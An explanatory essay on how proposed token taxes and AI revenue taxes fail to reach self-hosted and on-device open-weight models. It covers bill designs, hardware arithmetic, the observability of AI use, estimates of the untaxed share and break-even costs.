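# Self-hosted and on-device AI as gaps in taxes on AI use

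## What a tax on AI use charges, and whom

The amount of a tax on AI use depends on how much work an AI model does for the people using it. The tax may be a fixed sum for every unit of text the model handles (a token tax) or a percentage of what a company earns by selling access to the model (a tax on AI revenue). Both are forms of deployment tax. Interest in them grew in 2026, mainly because of worry about jobs. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so public revenue would fall if AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital. He sorts 34 possible taxes by who would pay them, from data centre operators and chip importers to AI companies and employers. Of the 34, the token tax and the tax on AI revenue charge for use most directly.

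Most designs for a deployment tax collect the money from the company that sells access to a model. But some models are free to download, and a person who runs one at home or in a private data centre doesn't buy access from anyone. Whether the tax can apply to that person depends on what the law taxes and whom it makes liable.

### Models, providers and taxes

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model takes in and produces text or other data in small units called tokens. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes billions of calculations, so most operators run inference on accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) that do this arithmetic quickly.

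Some developers keep their models' weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An API provider is a company that runs a model on machines it owns or rents and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests. Self-hosting means running a model for one's own use on hardware one owns or rents, without buying access from an API provider. Self-hosting on a phone, laptop or home computer is called on-device inference.

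A tax's base is the quantity or value to which its rate applies. A percentage tax takes a share of a price or of revenue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model usage, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A per-unit tax takes the same amount for each unit, whatever the unit's price. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process, though he never said what fraction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. When prices vary, a per-unit tax raises the cost of cheaper models by a larger percentage. A charge of ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to the cost of a model that sells for $10 per million and doubles the cost of one that sells for ten cents.

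The collection point is the transaction or party at which the state charges the tax and receives the money. The party that pays the state may not be the one that bears the cost. A shop sends sales tax to the state, for example, but its customers bear most of the cost.

### One prompt, with and without a sale

Suppose a user sends a contract to an API provider and asks for a summary. The provider's software splits the prompt into 3,000 tokens, and its accelerators process them and generate a 1,000-token answer. A meter records both counts against the customer's account. If the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (invented but ordinary prices), the call costs 1.6 cents. A 10% token tax adds 0.16 cents. At the end of the month, the provider bills the customer for all their calls and passes the tax to the treasury.

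Almost all of this chain already exists, except for the last transfer. AI companies already track usage to work out what to charge their largest customers, as an op-ed in The American Prospect observed in support of such a tax. A few companies with billing departments are also much easier for a tax authority to deal with than millions of users.

Now the user downloads an open-weight model and gives it the same contract. The user's own machine splits the text into tokens, runs the model and produces a summary. If the model is the same one the provider was running, the token counts are also the same. But there is no sale, so there is no price, no invoice and no second party who could report the transaction. A percentage tax on the price of access therefore raises nothing. A per-unit tax could still apply in principle, since the model processed 4,000 tokens, but only the user, who would owe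 the tax, is in a position to count them.

Many companies run open-weight models in data centres and sell access by the token, as the developers of closed models do. These API providers have customers and invoices, so a tax at the point of sale applies to sales of access to open-weight models too.

| How the user gets the output | What the user pays for at the time | Does a tax on sales of access reach it? |
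|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | Access to the model | Yes |
| Open-weight model through an API | Access to the model | Yes |
| Open-weight model on rented accelerators | Machine time | No, though a tax on machine time could |
| Open-weight model on the user's own server, laptop or phone | Electricity | No |

The same gap can arise with a closed model. When a developer uses its own unreleased model for its own research, it sells nothing, so a tax on sales would miss that use too.

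### Three designs

In *Position*, a paper urging machine learning researchers to study token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) define a token tax as a usage-based surcharge on model inference at the point of sale. In their example, an AI company that sells $1 of tokens at a 10% tax rate pays the government $0.10. They would set separate rates for each family of models, partly because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. They would collect the tax in the customer's country, so that countries with no AI companies also receive revenue, and exempt companies below a revenue threshold. Because AI companies could under-report their tokens, they want compute providers, the companies that rent out the hardware, to check the counts.

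Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would go untaxed. This exemption is hard to reconcile with their treatment of self-hosting as an unsolved problem. They worry that a company could evade the tax by running open models internally, where regulators can't see them, instead of buying from APIs. But if that company uses the model to make its own products, its use is intermediate, and it would have owed nothing on the API either. Read strictly, the exemption leaves a much smaller gap, mostly private people running models for themselves. It also weakens one of the paper's arguments for the tax, that it should remove the fiscal incentive for companies to choose AI over human workers, because those companies are business users.

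The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, takes a different line. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on 6 August 2026 with two co-sponsors, and the official record in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) gives its purpose as "a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and a new agency to create jobs. A company would compute two amounts each year and pay the higher. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, one is a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes. The other is a percentage of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. The rates are 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise with unemployment above that. (The bill uses the measure called U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work.)

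Accounts of the bill differ on a point that matters for self-hosting. PolicyRisk gives the base as tokens "processed", while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes it as the value of the tokens that companies "sell". PolicyRisk's description seems to fit the bill's formula better. The tax is the larger of 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue, so the token amount applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If the base counted only tokens sold at their market price, their value could not exceed revenue, and the token amount would never apply. It can apply only if the base includes tokens that the company gives away, uses itself or sells far below their value. For instance, if a provider processes $200 million worth of tokens, sells half at market price and gives away the rest,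 the token amount is $4 million and the revenue amount is $3 million, so it would owe $4 million.

This is an inference from the rates, and the wording of the statute would have to settle it. If the base is tokens processed, the tax can be calculated even when nobody sells anything, unlike a surcharge on sales. Not every self-hoster would be liable, however. According to PolicyRisk, the tax falls on those who develop, sell access to or modify qualifying foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models on which others can build. An insurer that downloads such a model and runs it unchanged does none of these things, but one that trains it further on its own claims files might well count as modifying it. The bill also has a special rule for open-weight models, under which the company deploying one pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

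Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a third design, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, on 24 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the bill would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits with three taxes: one on digital advertising revenue, one on the excess profits of AI firms, and one on AI use, based on the data generated. Only the tax on AI use is a deployment tax, and its unit is unusual. Leahey (2026), in a post about the bill's "odd choices", quotes a Bloomberg Tax commentary that found the bill prices "computational processing" and then defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

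Ten kilobytes of plain English text is very roughly 2,500 tokens. The size of an output has little to do with the computing needed to produce it. A model may work through thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before it answers "no", and a one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units however little computing it took. The unit can also be applied to self-hosted AI, because a laptop generates kilobytes just as a data centre does, whether or not anyone pays for them. But Kelly's bill targets the largest technology companies, so it would not tax the laptop's output. Roll Call gives no figure for how large a company has to be. Self-hosters below the threshold would escape the tax because of their size, even though their output could be measured in the bill's units.

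### Why the purpose of the tax matters

How serious these gaps are depends on whether the government wants the tax to raise revenue or to discourage some uses of AI. The two aims conflict because a tax that sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, as Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*.

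If the aim is revenue, there is a reasonable case for exempting business use. Suppose a software firm pays tax on the tokens it uses to write a program, and its customers then pay sales tax on the program. The state has taxed the tokens twice, and the firm has a reason to use fewer tokens even if that makes the software costlier to produce. Value-added taxes avoid this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy, so only the final consumer bears it. Irwin and colleagues take their exemption from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, on the ground that it avoids distorting the development of AI. With business use exempt, a company that self-hosts AI for its own production causes no loss of revenue. When self-hosting replaces a taxable purchase, the state loses the tax on that purchase, but it can tolerate a fair amount of this, as it does when people grow their own vegetables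 instead of buying them.

A corrective tax, by contrast, is meant to make users or sellers pay for the harm their activity causes others, and that harm does not depend on a sale. A power station that burns coal from its own mine pollutes as much as one that buys its coal. Likewise, a fraudster who writes deceptive messages with a model on a home computer does the same damage as one who pays an API provider. There is therefore no corrective reason to exempt a harmful use because nobody sold it or because the user is a business.

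H.R. 10044 has both aims. It would raise money for a jobs programme, and Casar's office also expects it to save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage that companies now get when they automate. The second aim depends on taxing business use of AI. If the insurer replaces its claims clerks with a downloaded model, the clerks lose their jobs just as they would if it had bought tokens, but a tax charged only on API providers would give it a reason to choose the download.

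### Four other places to collect

To charge self-hosted use, a state has to find some other transaction or party, and there are four candidates. It could charge publishers when they release the weights, or charge for hardware when someone makes, imports or buys accelerators and the devices that contain them. It could also charge compute providers, who rent out machines without necessarily knowing what runs on them, or the users who run the models. Ramzanali's list already includes taxes on chips, data centres and cloud computing, and it names enterprise users among those who might pay for AI products, but none of its 34 headings is a charge on releasing weights. The candidates also cover different kinds of self-hosting. All four could apply to an open-weight model on a rented cluster, but a charge on compute providers would miss the same model running on a phone or a company's own server.

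## Running models without an AI provider

To run an open-weight model, a person needs the weights, a program that runs them and a machine with enough memory to hold them. The weights and the program are usually free. Public sites such as Hugging Face offer thousands of models, and Ollama, a popular program for personal computers, takes a few minutes to install. The machine costs money, and its memory largely determines which models it can run and how fast.

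### From download to answer

The user with the 3,000-token contract starts by downloading a file of weights, which the program copies from disk into memory. The program then passes all the contract's tokens through the model together, which is fast because the chip can work on many tokens in parallel. The model writes its 1,000-token summary one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to go through the weights again for each one. After the download, none of this needs an internet connection.

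A simple rule gives the memory the machine must have:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

A model's weights file stores numbers called parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up about 2 GB for a model with 4 billion parameters, about 35 GB for one with 70 billion, and about 500 GB for one with a trillion.

The working memory holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, it takes about a third of a megabyte per token at the usual precision. The contract and its summary would need 1.3 GB, but a conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 33 GB, nearly as much as the compressed weights. Long conversations also strain local machines in other ways. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a comparison of cloud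 and local models, found that error-fixing sessions of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens overwhelmed the software driving a desktop Mac's GPU, and classed that task as impractical to run locally for now.

Developers often publish model weights at 16 bits each. Users can compress them by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each small group of weights also shares a scale factor that fits those values to the group's range. The scale factors take up space too, and real 4-bit files are perhaps a tenth larger than 4 bits per weight would suggest.

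Compressing a model can reduce the hardware a company has to buy. In *The tokenomics of self-hosted LLMs* (2026), the software company Red Hat estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model may need up to four H100 accelerators, or one if the company compresses the weights to 8 bits. The weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits and 70 GB at 8, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so only the compressed weights fit on one. Compression also causes some loss of quality. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 small open-weight models on hardware ranging from a phone to data centre accelerators. On an iPhone 16 Pro, cutting a 4-billion-parameter model from 8 bits to 4 reduced the average time per query from 55 seconds to 37, and its accuracy from 40.5% to 38%.

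Speed also depends mostly on memory. For a single user, fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can fetch from memory each second. At 1,000 GB per second, the 35 GB model can write at most 29 tokens a second, so the summary would take at least 35 seconds. Actual speeds are lower, partly because the chip also has to read the working memory. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements, speed increased roughly in proportion to bandwidth. Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end laptops and desktops, has nine times the bandwidth of the iPhone's chip and answered queries about ten times as fast with the same 4-bit model.

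Many of the largest models use only part of their weights for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, a small component picks which blocks of weights to apply, and the chip skips the rest. Amazon's Ergo, one of the leading open-weight models compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 27.5 GB for each token instead of 550 GB. The machine still needs room for all 550 GB because the next token may use different blocks.

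| Model at 4 bits | Memory for the weights | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s | Smallest typical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 500 tokens/s | Recent phone |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 29 tokens/s | Laptop with 64 GB of memory |
| 1 trillion, all in use | 500 GB | 2 tokens/s | Server with eight accelerators |
| 1.1 trillion, 55 billion in use | 550 GB | 36 tokens/s | Server with eight accelerators |

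The phone in the first row has far less memory bandwidth than 1,000 GB per second. At the iPhone's 60 GB per second, it can generate at most 30 tokens a second.

The ceiling applies to one user at a time. A busy server can fetch a block of weights once and use it to compute the next token in dozens of conversations, a technique called batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that running 64 queries together on one of Nvidia's data centre chips cut the energy per query by a factor of 11 to 20. A laptop with one owner rarely has that many queries to run at once, which is one reason API providers can often undercut self-hosters on price.

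### What outsiders can observe

A company that builds its own cluster buys accelerators from a manufacturer or dealer, so at least the seller has a record of the sale. Its electricity supplier knows how much power the building uses. The company can also count its own tokens. Red Hat's platform for running models, for instance, reports use by person and by team. But the count stays inside the company, and an outsider can't reconstruct it from the hardware, which may run far below capacity. Red Hat gives the example of a system that could process 1,440 million tokens a day but processes 50 million, about 3% of its capacity.

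Even a chip's capacity is hard to determine from sales records. The research group Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do. The index also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Electricity use is no better as a proxy for tokens. In the batching test, the chip drew 255 watts when it ran one query at a time and 883 watts when it ran 64 at once. An inspector who knew the energy use but not the batch size could misjudge the number of queries more than tenfold.

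When a company rents accelerators, the compute provider knows who the customer is, which machines it has and for how many hours. The provider can also measure the machines' power draw and volume of network traffic. But the customer controls the software and normally encrypts the traffic, so the provider usually doesn't know whether the machines are running a language model, training one or rendering a film.

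Consumer devices leave the least evidence of AI use. Buying a phone or laptop doesn't show AI use, because the buyer may never use it for that. Downloading 35 GB of weights looks much like downloading a large video game, and users can pass on copies by memory stick. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, the phone drew about 10 watts while running a model and the M4 Max drew about 240, too little to stand out in a household's electricity bill.

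A home set-up can still be detected on the network. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the traffic of a computer running Ollama and identified three leaks: an interface that other machines can use without a password, a setting that opens it to the whole network, and usage data that add-on programs send to their developers. All three depend on how the user configures the software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it is running on.

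| Trace | Company's own cluster | Rented accelerators | Phone, laptop or home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Seller knows buyer and quantity | Seller knows only the compute provider | Shop sells a general-purpose device |
| Rental hours | None | Compute provider bills for them | None |
| Electricity | Supplier meters the site | Data centre can meter the machines | Too little to stand out |
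| Network traffic | Can stay inside the company | Provider can measure volume but not read content | None needed after the download |
| Tokens | Only the company can count them | Only the customer can count them | Only the user can count them, and few do |

### How far self-hosted models trail

The better the downloadable models are, the more work users can move off an API. Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For an open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

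Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it keeps growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Several other flagship releases since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. In May 2026, Epoch AI used its own capabilities index and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to what users would notice. The lag also varies by skill, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

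These figures describe models that mostly need a server. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has newer figures, measured in points on an Artificial Analysis index rather than in months. In September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model, the best that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. A company with a rack of servers can thus stay fairly close to the frontier, and much closer than someone with one graphics card.

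Many requests don't need a frontier model, however. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested local models on about a million queries, roughly half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71% successfully, compared with 23% for the best local model of 2023 and 49% for the best of 2024. Choosing the best of the 20-odd models for each query would raise the figure to 88.7%.

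That last number is more of a ceiling than a forecast, because reaching it requires knowing in advance which model will succeed. For the 71%, a local answer to a ChatGPT prompt passed if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. That model is also open-weight, so passing did not mean matching the best closed model. GPT-OSS-120B also needs around 60 GB of memory at 4 bits, and the machine in the study had 128 GB, far more than most laptops. The phone, running a 4-billion-parameter model, got 38% right.

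Local models also did much better on single questions than as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools. On 165 general-assistant tasks, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 14% of the time on the M4 Max and 16% on a server with eight H100s. The low success rate was evidently due more to the model than to the machine, although the M4 Max took eleven times as long. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) likewise concludes that models small enough for a user's device are not ready to run agent tasks alone. It studies a system in which a large cloud model writes a program and a small local model answers the program's questions about the user's data. A tax on sales of access would apply to writing the program but not to reading the data, which could account for most of the tokens.

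The size of the gap depends heavily on agents. They generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. A laptop that can answer most of its owner's questions may still process only a small share of the owner's tokens if the owner also uses an agent that runs in the cloud.

### Estimating the untaxed share

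Suppose API providers pay the deployment tax on every token they process for other people, including users of free services. The untaxed share of inference then consists of self-hosting and whatever AI developers run for their own purposes. Leaving aside the developers' own use, this share depends on how much inference uses open-weight models and how much of that users run themselves. There is reasonable evidence on the use of open-weight models but very little on who runs them.

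Menlo's report draws on a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of companies' use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts open-weight use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. If that is 19% of all use, the total is around 15,000 trillion. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it has some interest in a low figure for open ones.

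The survey doesn't show how many of the 2,900 trillion tokens companies processed on machines they owned or rented. The spending figure doesn't show this either, even though self-hosters buy no tokens. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, a 19% share of tokens works out at 4.2% of spending, almost exactly what Menlo reports. So Menlo may have priced every open-weight token as if it had been bought, or it may have counted only purchased tokens. In the second case, self-hosted use would come on top of the 19%.

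It is also unclear whether the rise from 11% to 19% is a lasting trend. In an earlier survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) put open-weight models at 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months before. Workloads and tokens are different measures, but the share seems so far to have moved up and down between 11% and 19%.

Other surveys suggest why many firms would rather have someone else run the model. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, reported by The Decoder, large companies that prefer closed models cited a shortage of in-house talent, among other reasons. In the developer survey in Mozilla's report, more developers used open-weight models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open-weight projects reached production 12 percentage points less often. Nearly a quarter of respondents named complex deployment, hosting or scaling as an obstacle. In Menlo's survey, 91% of developers who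 train models further for their own purposes rely on outside partners. These developers are probably among the most likely to self-host, although the partner that helps with training may not be the one that later runs the model.

Routing services have exact token counts, but for a different population. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the total by late 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens there were open-weight, according to Mozilla. All of this is hosted use, which a tax on API providers would cover, so the figures show how popular open-weight models are among developers who shop around for models but include no self-hosting. Menlo's figures also imply that OpenRouter carries only about 5% of the whole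 market, or some 700 trillion of 15,000 trillion tokens a month.

A single API provider could be larger. If Fireworks, an American company that mainly runs open-weight models, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, it handles about 1,200 trillion a month, equal to two-fifths of all the open-weight use in Menlo's estimate. If all its customers belonged to the population that Menlo describes, at most three-fifths would remain for self-hosters and every other API provider together. Some of its customers surely fall outside that population, which would leave more for self-hosters, but Fireworks also has several large competitors, which leave less.

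Public download counts can't be converted into the number of tokens a model processes. One download may serve a company's whole workforce for a year, while another may go to a student who tries the model once and deletes it. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly for testing. The counts also include downloads by hosting companies, whose use of the models is taxable.

Internet scans come closest to observing self-hosters directly. They search for Ollama servers that their owners have left open to the public, on purpose or by mistake. The counts vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by an independent researcher, reports more than 25,000 in April 2026, from a search that had found only 1,139 the previous September. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the scanning company Censys,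 counted 175,000, according to SecurityWeek.

The estimates differ partly because of method. The researcher who found the 22-fold rise thinks better indexing by the search engine explains some but not all of it. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Censys found that exposed AI tools of all kinds rose by a little over 60% in nine months. That makes a true 22-fold increase in seven months hard to believe.

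Even the largest count amounts to very little inference. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that 8% to 12% of servers are handling requests at any one time. If a tenth of 175,000 servers are busy and each writes 30 tokens a second, they produce 1.4 trillion tokens a month. If they also read ten tokens for every one they write, the total is about 15 trillion, or 0.1% of the 15,000 trillion. However, the great majority of self-hosters never appear in a scan, because Ollama's default setting blocks outside access and companies normally put their servers behind a firewall. Nobody knows how many hidden machines there are for each exposed one.

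Records of who owns accelerators could in principle put an upper limit on estimates of a company's AI use on its own cluster, since it can't run more than its chips allow. They don't help with rented machines, because the ownership record is the same whether a large cloud company's chip is serving that company's own API or an insurer's private copy of Kimi. The records also usually leave out phones and laptops.

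There is no direct measurement of self-hosted or on-device use, so the best available estimate is a range built from stated assumptions. The low case uses Menlo's 19% and assumes that self-hosters run a tenth of it, in line with the 9% of developers who train models further without an outside partner. It also includes 10 million personal devices, each processing 10,000 tokens a day, which add almost nothing to the total. The high case uses OpenRouter's one-third share, partly to allow for self-hosted tokens that Menlo may not have counted. It attributes to self-hosters all of the three-fifths that Fireworks would leave at the assumed 40 trillion tokens a day. It also assumes 100 million devices, each processing 250,000 tokens a day, far more than an ordinary user's chats would need.

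| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens, apart from personal devices | 19% | 33% |
| Part of that share on machines the user owns or rents | 10% | 60% |
| Self-hosting on clusters and rented accelerators, as a share of all tokens | 2% | 20% |
| On-device inference, as a share of all tokens | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| **Untaxed share** | **About 2%** | **About 25%** |

Both cases assume that the rest of the world resembles American business, which is doubtful, and that no one has yet changed their behaviour because of a tax. Both also count every token equally. Open-weight tokens are much cheaper, so at Menlo's average prices self-hosted tokens would be only about 0.4% of the total value in the low case and 7% in the high one. A percentage tax would therefore lose much less revenue than the token counts suggest. The true self-hosted share of tokens is probably nearer the low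 case, since the high case assumes that Fireworks is the only API provider with open-weight customers.

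## When a tax makes self-hosting cheaper

A tax on sales of access raises the price for people who buy from an API provider, but doesn't affect those who already run their own models. Whether API customers switch to self-hosting depends on what it would cost them to run a model, and that cost varies between users by far more than the few per cent that most proposed taxes would add.

### The break-even price

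In dollars per million tokens:

cost of self-hosting = H ÷ (q × u) + staff cost + quality loss

H is the hourly cost of the hardware, q is the number of tokens (in millions) it can process in an hour at full load, and u is the fraction of that capacity the user fills. The staff cost is the monthly wage bill for running the system, divided by the millions of tokens it processes that month. The quality loss is what the user gives up, in money, if the open-weight model is weaker than the one on the API. It is zero if both are the same model. If the API provider passes the whole tax on to customers, self-hosting pays once

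API price × (1 + tax rate) > cost of self-hosting

In a hypothetical example, a company rents a server for $24 an hour. The server can process 12 million tokens an hour, and the company keeps it 80% busy, so the hardware costs $2.50 per million tokens. At that rate the server processes about 7 billion tokens a month, so staff costs of $20,000 a month add $2.85 per million and bring the total to about $5.35. If an API charges $3 per million tokens for equally good output, self-hosting is cheaper only if the tax on the API exceeds about 78%.

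A larger company fills ten such servers, and the same staff look after all of them. Its staff cost falls to 29 cents per million tokens and its total cost to about $2.79, so self-hosting is cheaper for it even without a tax.

Somewhere between the two companies is a level of use at which the options cost the same. A tax lowers that level:

| Tax rate | API price with tax | Monthly use at which self-hosting breaks even |
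|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | 40 billion tokens |
| 2% | $3.06 | 36 billion |
| 10% | $3.30 | 25 billion |
| 50% | $4.50 | 10 billion |
| 78% | $5.35 | 7 billion |

The token tax in H.R. 10044 starts at 2%. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10%. In the example, a 2% tax gives only companies that use between 36 and 40 billion tokens a month a new reason to switch to self-hosting. Even at the top of that range, they would save $2,400 a month, which might not cover the cost of switching.

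The tax rate at which a company switches to self-hosting is sensitive to the other terms in the formula. If the larger company thinks the API's model is worth an extra $1 per million tokens, it won't switch until the tax reaches 26%. If its servers are busy only 20% of the time, its cost rises to $11.14 per million tokens and the tax would have to be about 270%. Low use raises the cost per token of both hardware and staff, because both are spread over fewer tokens.

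### What self-hosting costs in practice

The best measurements of this effect come from Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*. Chitral Patil is an engineer at the American insurer GEICO, though he did the study independently. He ran three open-weight models on Nvidia H100 accelerators and raised the number of requests step by step from one per second to 200. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on one accelerator at $6.98 an hour, the costs were:

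| Requests per second | Share of peak output | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 |
| 10 | 40% | $0.79 |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 |

For one version of a Qwen model, the cost at one request per second was 36 times the cost at full load. One request per second is more than 86,000 a day, so a company can have quite a lot of use and still leave the accelerator nearly idle. (These costs count only the tokens the model writes. Each request also had twice as many tokens for it to read, so the cost per token of either kind is about a third of the figures shown.)

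The costs in the cheapest rows are also hard to achieve when people are waiting for answers. At 100 requests per second, half of the requests waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first token. Patil calculated the cost of meeting a stricter standard, under which 99% of requests get a first token within 0.3 seconds and the rest of the answer follows without noticeable pauses. That cost was 13% to 91% above the minimum, depending on the model. The 80% in the example is therefore a demanding target for a live service, especially one that customers or staff use only in the daytime. Red Hat suggests running batch jobs overnight on machines a company owns, and shutting down rented ones when demand is low.

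Patil's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* compares an API to a taxi and self-hosting to a rental car, which costs the same per day however little it is driven. API providers keep their machines busy by batching many customers' requests, and they seem to have passed much of the saving on. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) looked at 2024 prices for two Llama models and found that providers charged less than twice what the accelerators cost to rent. To match the API on cost, a company that rents the same hardware at the same price would have to keep it at least half as busy as the provider does, before counting staff costs. A 2% tax on API use lowers that minimum from 50% to 49%.

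Estimates of the full cost of self-hosting support the same conclusion. ML6 (2026), a consultancy that helps companies choose between self-hosting and using an API, estimates that running a small model reliably on rented hardware costs $3,800 a month. Its estimate is $22,000 for a model of 70 to 120 billion parameters and $75,000 for one like GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. Dividing the monthly cost by an API's price per token gives the number of tokens a month at which self-hosting breaks even. The small model breaks even at about 300 million tokens a month when the alternative is GPT-5.5 at $12.50 per million tokens. It needs more than 50 billion tokens a month when the alternative is an API provider selling OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 6.6 cents per million.

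The first of those results favors self-hosting only for narrow, repetitive jobs such as sorting documents, because a small model can't replace GPT-5.5 for other work. The threshold is much higher when a company hosts the same model it now buys. A company that buys GLM-5.2 through an API at about $1.57 would have to use 48 billion tokens a month before running it privately paid off, or 47 billion with a 2% tax.

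Owning the hardware doesn't necessarily make self-hosting cheaper than using an API. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the price of the accelerators for gpt-oss-120b at $30,000 and their capacity at 139 million tokens a month, apparently assuming use only in working hours. Over four years, the hardware alone would cost about $4.50 per million tokens. Running it around the clock would cut this to roughly $1.10, still many times the 6.6 cents that a customer pays for the same model through an API. ML6 estimates that even the owner of a gigawatt of AI data centres would spend about ten cents per million tokens, averaged across typical use.

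Anyone who wants cheaper tokens can buy access to an open-weight model from another API provider, which is easier than self-hosting. A percentage tax would raise less from that purchase because the price is lower, but the use would still be taxed.

### Percentage and per-token taxes

A percentage tax leaves the relative prices of closed and open-weight models on APIs unchanged, while a per-token tax weighs most on the cheapest models. Mark Cuban, an American investor, has proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. At ML6's prices for July 2026, which assume 70% input and 30% output, a charge of the full 50 cents would compare with model prices like this:

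| Model on an API | Price per million tokens | 50 cents as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $22.00 | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | $12.50 | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.57 | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | $0.29 | 175% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | $0.07 | 758% |

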